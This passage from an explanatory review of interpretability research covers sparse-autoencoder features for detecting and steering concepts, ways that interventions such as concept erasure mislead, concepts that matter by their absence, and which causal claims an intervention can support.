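| Learned feature that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

When Wu and colleagues chose learned features by their labels, the features were much worse than difference in means at detecting concepts. Choosing them with the training examples instead removed most of the gap, so the labels were the main problem. But even these features were hardly better than counting words, which doesn't use the model's internals.

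A method can detect a concept well and still steer the network poorly. The linear classifier was among the best methods at detection but the worst in the table at steering. Choosing features that were better for detection did not improve steering either.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated learned features. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each forum, they looked for features that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

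With this procedure, learned features steered about as well as the LoRA reference on several forums, though less well than prompting. Features chosen only for how well they matched a tag did nearly as well as those that had also passed a test of their effect on the output. So a feature that detects a concept well can also control it, at least among the best matches.

The LoRA score isn't quite comparable, because it came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Easier concepts don't explain everything, since learned features also closed most of the gap with prompting in how well responses included the concept. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 pairs, whereas the benchmark had sampled from the existing labels. Their result shows that some learned features steer well, but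 it doesn't show that a good feature exists for every concept someone might choose.

Their method also needs labelled examples, so it loses the main advantage of learned features. Wu and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, unlike the supervised methods, don't require anyone to know the concepts beforehand. Learned features may therefore be better suited to finding unknown concepts than to tracking known ones. This is a fair objection to the benchmark, which can't measure discovery because it gives every method a list of concepts. But it isn't evidence that learned features are good at discovery.

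### How interventions mislead

An intervention can produce an activation that the network would never compute from a real input. Erasing a concept from (3, 1) gave (1.44, −1.08). If the layer ends with a ReLU, its outputs are never negative, so no picture could produce the −1.08. The network wasn't trained on such activations, so its answer may change because the activation is unusual rather than because the concept is missing.

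SpLiCE, an erasure method, first rebuilds the activation from a few concepts. Canizales and colleagues found that, for one type of network, the rebuilt activation often changed the prediction before they had erased anything, so they stopped using SpLiCE on those networks. Running the procedure with nothing erased is an easy check that would catch many such errors. Wu and colleagues found that, with every steering method they tested, larger changes to the activations made the responses follow the instruction less well.

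Erasing one concept can also disturb another. Suppose "bed" has the direction (1, 0), "lamp" has (0.6, 0.8), and a picture with both has the activation (1.6, 0.8). The activation has a strength of 1.6 along each direction. Subtracting the part along "bed" leaves (0, 0.8), and the strength of "lamp" falls from 1.6 to 0.64. If the label changes, the cause could be the loss of "bed" or the weakening of "lamp".

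Canizales and colleagues designed an erasure method that avoids this by holding the strengths of the other concepts fixed. Here it would give (0, 2), which has a strength of zero for "bed" and still 1.6 for "lamp". But keeping "lamp" fixed raises the second number from 0.8 to 2, which may be larger than anything the network normally computes.

To measure such interference between two learned features, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, use the quantity

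$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are their strengths. If two features never fire together, the interference is zero however similar their directions are. The features for "the" and for possessives such as "whose", which pointed in similar directions but rarely fired on the same word, would have little.

The squared length of a rebuilt activation includes terms shared between pairs of features. If two features each have a strength of 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, the squared length is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and the last term, a third of the total, belongs to neither feature alone. In sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with separate encoder and decoder directions, these shared terms added up to 40 to 50% of the squared length when their signs were ignored, and 15 to 25% after positive and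 negative terms partly cancelled.

Interference on this scale makes it doubtful that researchers can remove one feature without affecting the others. Costa and Tolooshams caution that they measured how features combine in the rebuilt activation, not the effect on the model's behaviour. The evidence on behaviour comes from Mueller and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which changing the best feature for one concept often changed other concepts in the output.

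### Concepts that matter by their absence

Erasing parts of a picture can't reveal that the network relied on something being absent. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed. A neuron can do this with a positive weight from a detector of setter features and a negative weight from a detector of the other breed's snout. Ordinary attributions for a setter picture miss the negative weight because the picture doesn't contain that snout, so there is nothing to score.

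To find such concepts, Hesse and colleagues looked for the image patches that activated a neuron least. They then pasted these patches into a corner of each of the 100 pictures that activated the neuron most. The table gives the average activation for two networks in the last layer before classification.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
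| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Any pasted patch makes a picture look unnatural, but random patches had little effect, so most of the drop must come from what the suppressing patches show. In several cases, features of one dog breed suppressed neurons that responded to a similar breed, which would help the network tell the two apart. The drop was smaller in a third network, a vision transformer, where the average fell from −0.14 to −0.24 with suppressing patches and to −0.18 with random ones.

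The absence of a concept also matters when repairing a network. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. An existing remedy penalises a network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The network can still use the patch's absence as evidence that a lesion is malignant, so Hesse and colleagues extended the penalty to cover that.

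| Training | Accuracy with no patches | Accuracy on malignant lesions with patches |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 51% | 0% |
| Penalty on presence | 77% | 17% |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 81% | 43% |

With the extended penalty, the network matched the 81% accuracy of one trained on pictures without patches, but it still missed more than half of the malignant lesions that had a patch. Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty removed the bias is therefore too strong.

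Absent concepts also undermine the shortcut that Canizales and colleagues use to find sufficient sets. Suppose that a sink counts against "bedroom", but a picture with a bed, a lamp, a curtain and a sink still gets that label. The bed and lamp alone might also be enough, yet adding back the sink without the curtain could change the label. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that the assumption behind the shortcut held in the networks they tested, but it could fail wherever a network distinguishes similar classes by which concepts are absent.

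### What an intervention allows one to conclude

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026) argues that a claim about a network can be no stronger than the interventions that support it. The paper applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question to a language model that refuses harmful requests.

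| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations predict refusal? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusals |
| Does changing the activations cause refusal? | This change works on the kinds of prompt tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | It would have done so in this case | The same holds for other prompts |

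They consider most claims of the third kind unverifiable without controlled data. Researchers can rerun a network on the same input with a changed activation and see the result, but they can't tell from the rerun whether the network would have computed that activation if, say, the picture had contained no lamp. To find out, they would need a second picture that differed only in the lamp.

Even the right kind of intervention may produce results that fit several explanations. Suppose a researcher erases the lamp from pictures that contain a bed, a lamp and a curtain. The label never changes, so the researcher may conclude that the network ignores lamps. Erasing the lamp and the curtain together does change the label, but that result alone fits four rules: the label requires a bed with a lamp, with a curtain, with either, or with both. To show that either is enough, the researcher has to erase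 the lamp and the curtain separately as well as together.

If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can show which of the two a direction represents. Joshi and colleagues compare this problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does. Steering has a similar limit, because a direction that makes a model more polite may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

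One study of 186 claims in 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. For instance, a paper might report that a component "encodes" a concept when the researchers had only changed the component and observed the output. The study judged the strength of a claim largely by its verb, and acknowledges that some of these verbs may just be conventional.

Neel Nanda and others argue that researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks rather than by whether they recover the true variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail later. As an example, they cite 2025 work in which classifiers built on learned features failed when the data changed.

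The two positions suit different purposes. An engineer who steers a model only on prompts like those already tested doesn't need to know whether the direction is the model's own representation of politeness. Someone who expects the direction to work on unfamiliar prompts needs a reason to think so, and a high score on the tested prompts doesn't provide one.
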